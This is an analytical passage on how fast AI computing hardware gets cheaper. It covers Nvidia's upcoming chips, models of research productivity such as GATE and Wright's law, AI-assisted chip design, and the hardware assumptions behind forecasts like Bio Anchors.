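Feynman should follow in 2028. It will use TSMC's A16 process and stacked dies, according to *Nvidia durmuyor*, a report by the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Stacking shortens the wires between dies, which reduces the energy needed to move data. Intel may also do some of the manufacturing and packaging, according to Mujtaba's *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (2026).

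Going by TSMC's stated gains, A16 is about 1.27 times as dense as the 3-nanometre generation used for Rubin. For speed to double every year, Feynman would have to be four times as fast as Rubin, and the remaining factor of 3.2 would have to come from design, extra dies and number formats with fewer bits. To match the growth in 16-bit speed since the A100, which is 53 percent a year, Feynman would need to be only 2.3 times as fast as Rubin. Doubling the number of dies, along with the density gain, would be enough to achieve this.

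Nvidia is also splitting its product line. *Rubin HPC* (Schilling) describes a version of Rubin for scientific computing with more than 50,000 ordinary cores, about three times as many as the H100 has. Separate chips for science and AI would let Nvidia specialise each one further. Claims about whole systems will probably also become more common. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026), for example, reports a tenfold gain over Blackwell on AI agents, while Rubin's peak 4-bit speed is only 3.5 to 5 times Blackwell's.

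### More researchers for the same progress

Moore's Law has required more and more research to keep the same pace. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

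Each researcher was therefore contributing only an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The number of researchers needed doubled roughly every ten years. Over the same 43 years or so, the transistor count doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of research effort. Progress would have slowed if research budgets had stopped growing.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, turns this idea into a formula. The growth rate of hardware efficiency is proportional to

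(research spending)^0.14 × (efficiency already achieved)^(−0.077)

The second factor represents ideas getting harder to find. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, growth is 16 percent slower unless spending rises. To keep the old pace, companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much (10^(0.077/0.14) ≈ 3.5).

### Time, effort or output

Moore's Law makes progress depend on time alone. In *GATE* it depends on research spending, and in Wright's law it depends on how much the industry has produced. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number built. The general form is

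cost = a × (total output so far)^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data for each product.

Nagy and colleagues compared such rules in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production records for 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the early years and tested it on the later ones. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a rule that assumes cost falls at a steady rate over time did almost as well. The two rules give nearly the same forecast when production grows exponentially, as it had for most of the technologies. For example, if total output doubles every two years and each doubling halves the cost, the cost also halves every two years.

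Wright's law and a rule based on time give different predictions when output suddenly speeds up. If output starts doubling every year, Wright's law predicts that the cost will halve every year, while the rule based on time still predicts that it will halve every two years. The AI boom provides a test of these predictions. Sales of AI computing power surged from 2023 to 2025, yet performance per dollar rose only slightly faster than in the longer MIT series (49 percent a year against 41), and the uncertainty in the newer figure is larger than the difference.

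This is evidence against a strong version of Wright's law for AI chips, but it is not decisive. Buyers' prices include Nvidia's profit, so manufacturing costs may have fallen faster than prices. It is also unclear whether to count only AI chips as output or all wafers. TSMC learns from every wafer it makes, and AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025. If all wafers count, the AI boom has added much less to the industry's experience than sales of AI chips suggest.

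According to *GATE*, spending ten times as much on research should raise the growth rate by a factor of only 10^0.14 = 1.38, for example from 27.5 to 38 percent a year. The effect is small because much of the extra money goes into higher wages and other costs instead of more research. It would also be delayed, since developing a chip or building a factory takes years.

### Evidence on AI chip design

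AI could add research labour without raising wages. GATE's exponent for labour alone is 0.4, so ten times as many effective researchers would make growth 2.5 times as fast. But that exponent comes from a study of Stockfish, a chess program, and chip research, unlike research on chess programs, needs factories and physical experiments.

The best-documented results so far from using AI to design chips are improvements to parts of chips. Nvidia reported in 2022 that its PrefixRL system had designed adder circuits 25 percent smaller than those from standard design software and just as fast. The H100's architecture contains almost 13,000 copies of circuits designed by AI. But smaller adders save little on a whole chip, because much of its area and energy goes to memory and moving data.

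Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange blocks of circuits on several generations of TPUs. On the sixth generation, it placed 25 blocks and shortened their wires by an average of 6.2 percent compared with human layouts. But Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, found in 2023 that older optimisation methods generally did as well or better. Google replied that the group had skipped the system's pre-training and given it too little computing power.

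In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini language models, had removed unnecessary bits from an already optimised arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. It also made an important part of Gemini's training software 23 percent faster, but this cut total training time by only 1 percent, which shows that gains in one component can have little effect on the whole system. None of these examples is large enough to change the hardware trend, although systems that shorten the design cycle could have a larger effect than the savings in area and wiring suggest.

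### The growth rates forecasters assumed

Forecasts of advanced AI often include an assumption about how fast computing gets cheaper. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated when developers could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. She assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain by 2100. An account of her reasoning in *Transformative AI and Compute* shows how hardware could become 144 times as cheap in about 20 years:

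3 (better transistors) × 6 (chips designed for AI) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144

The three factors of two come from spreading research costs over more years, selling each design for longer, and producing in larger volumes. All three depend on progress slowing, because a factory or chip design that stays current for longer has more time to earn back its cost. A slowdown can therefore reduce the price of computing for a while.

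Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar growth rate. They estimated a 0.4 percent chance that AI could do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043, by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions. They thought the cost of running such an AI had to fall about 100,000-fold. Performance per dollar had risen 27 percent a year from the A100 to the H100, which over fifteen years gives a 38-fold gain. They expected hardware to improve between 10-fold and 100-fold, so most of the reduction would have to come from AI that needs less computation. They gave the required fall in cost a probability of 16 percent.

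| | Growth in operations per dollar, per year | Gain in fifteen years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, assumed | 27% | 38 times |
| Cotra, assumed | 32% | 64 times |
| Purchases from 2023 to 2025, 8-bit numbers | about 30% | about 50 times |
| MIT, 16-bit speed per dollar since 2007 | 41% | 170 times |
| Epoch AI, purchases from 2023 to 2025 | 49% | 400 times |

Both assumptions were reasonable when the forecasters made them. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* had found doubling times of 2.07 years for GPUs common in AI research and 2.95 years for the top GPUs, or growth of 40 and 26 percent a year. Recent growth has been close to both forecasts at 8 bits, and faster when 4-bit arithmetic is included. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were too optimistic about chip design, which they thought might keep adding about 50 percent every three years. Speed per transistor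 at 16 bits has not risen since the H100.

### How much the ceiling matters

GATE sets a ceiling on hardware efficiency at 10²³ operations per year for each dollar of hardware. The estimate starts from the physical limit of about 5 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. If electricity cost one cent per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of its usual price, a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10⁸ joules, enough for roughly 10²⁴ operations. Spreading them over ten years gives 10²³ a year. Plausible ceilings range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵.

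The model starts at 10¹⁸, the figure for an H100, which leaves room for a 100,000-fold gain. Part of that gain arises because the starting figure counts 16-bit operations and the ceiling counts 4-bit ones. If a 4-bit operation takes a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, as Ho and colleagues assume, the gain at constant precision would be only about 6,000-fold.

Growth in *GATE* slows steadily as hardware approaches the ceiling. After a 316-fold gain, which is halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, growth is half as fast as at the start. The table uses this rule for fifteen years and leaves out changes in research spending and the growing difficulty of research. GATE's initial rate of 27.5 percent, compounded continuously, equals 32 percent a year, the same as Cotra's.

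| Ceiling (operations per year per dollar) | Gain in fifteen years, starting at 32% a year | Gain in fifteen years, starting at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 22 times | 55 times |
| 10²³ | 32 times | 106 times |
| 10²⁵ | 38 times | 148 times |
| No ceiling | 62 times | 396 times |

With an initial growth rate of 32 percent, raising the ceiling 10,000-fold less than doubles the gain. Under the central ceiling, raising the initial growth rate from 32 to 49 percent more than triples the gain. Today's growth rate therefore matters more than the exact physical limit for forecasts of the next fifteen years, even though the limit is much less certain.

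### Why Bio Anchors was late

Cotra's central forecast for AI with human-level abilities was in the 2050s, and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of her model moved it to 2043. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that both dates are probably too late, mainly because algorithms improved faster than Cotra and Davidson assumed. Their estimates of the price of computing and of company spending were close. But they assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI later estimated three times. Because of this and smaller errors, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Putting Epoch AI's rates into Davidson's model moves its forecast to 2030.

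According to the review, Cotra's model had to cover a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. A calculation that assumes constant growth shows which rates matter most.

| Rates used | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 3.6 times | 22 years |
| Only hardware changed, from 32% to 49% a year | 4.1 times | 20 years |
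| Only algorithms changed, from 1.3-fold to threefold | 8.3 times | 13 years |
| Epoch AI's rates for everything | 10.7 times | 12 years |

The faster hardware trend moves the forecast about two years earlier, and the faster progress in algorithms moves it almost nine years earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that the whole Bio Anchors model depended on Moore's Law continuing. On these numbers, it depended much more on algorithms, the part Cotra said she had studied least.

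Hardware would matter more if spending on training stopped growing. With flat spending, a tenfold increase in training compute would take almost ten years at the 27 percent growth a year that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume, compared with about six years at the recent rate.
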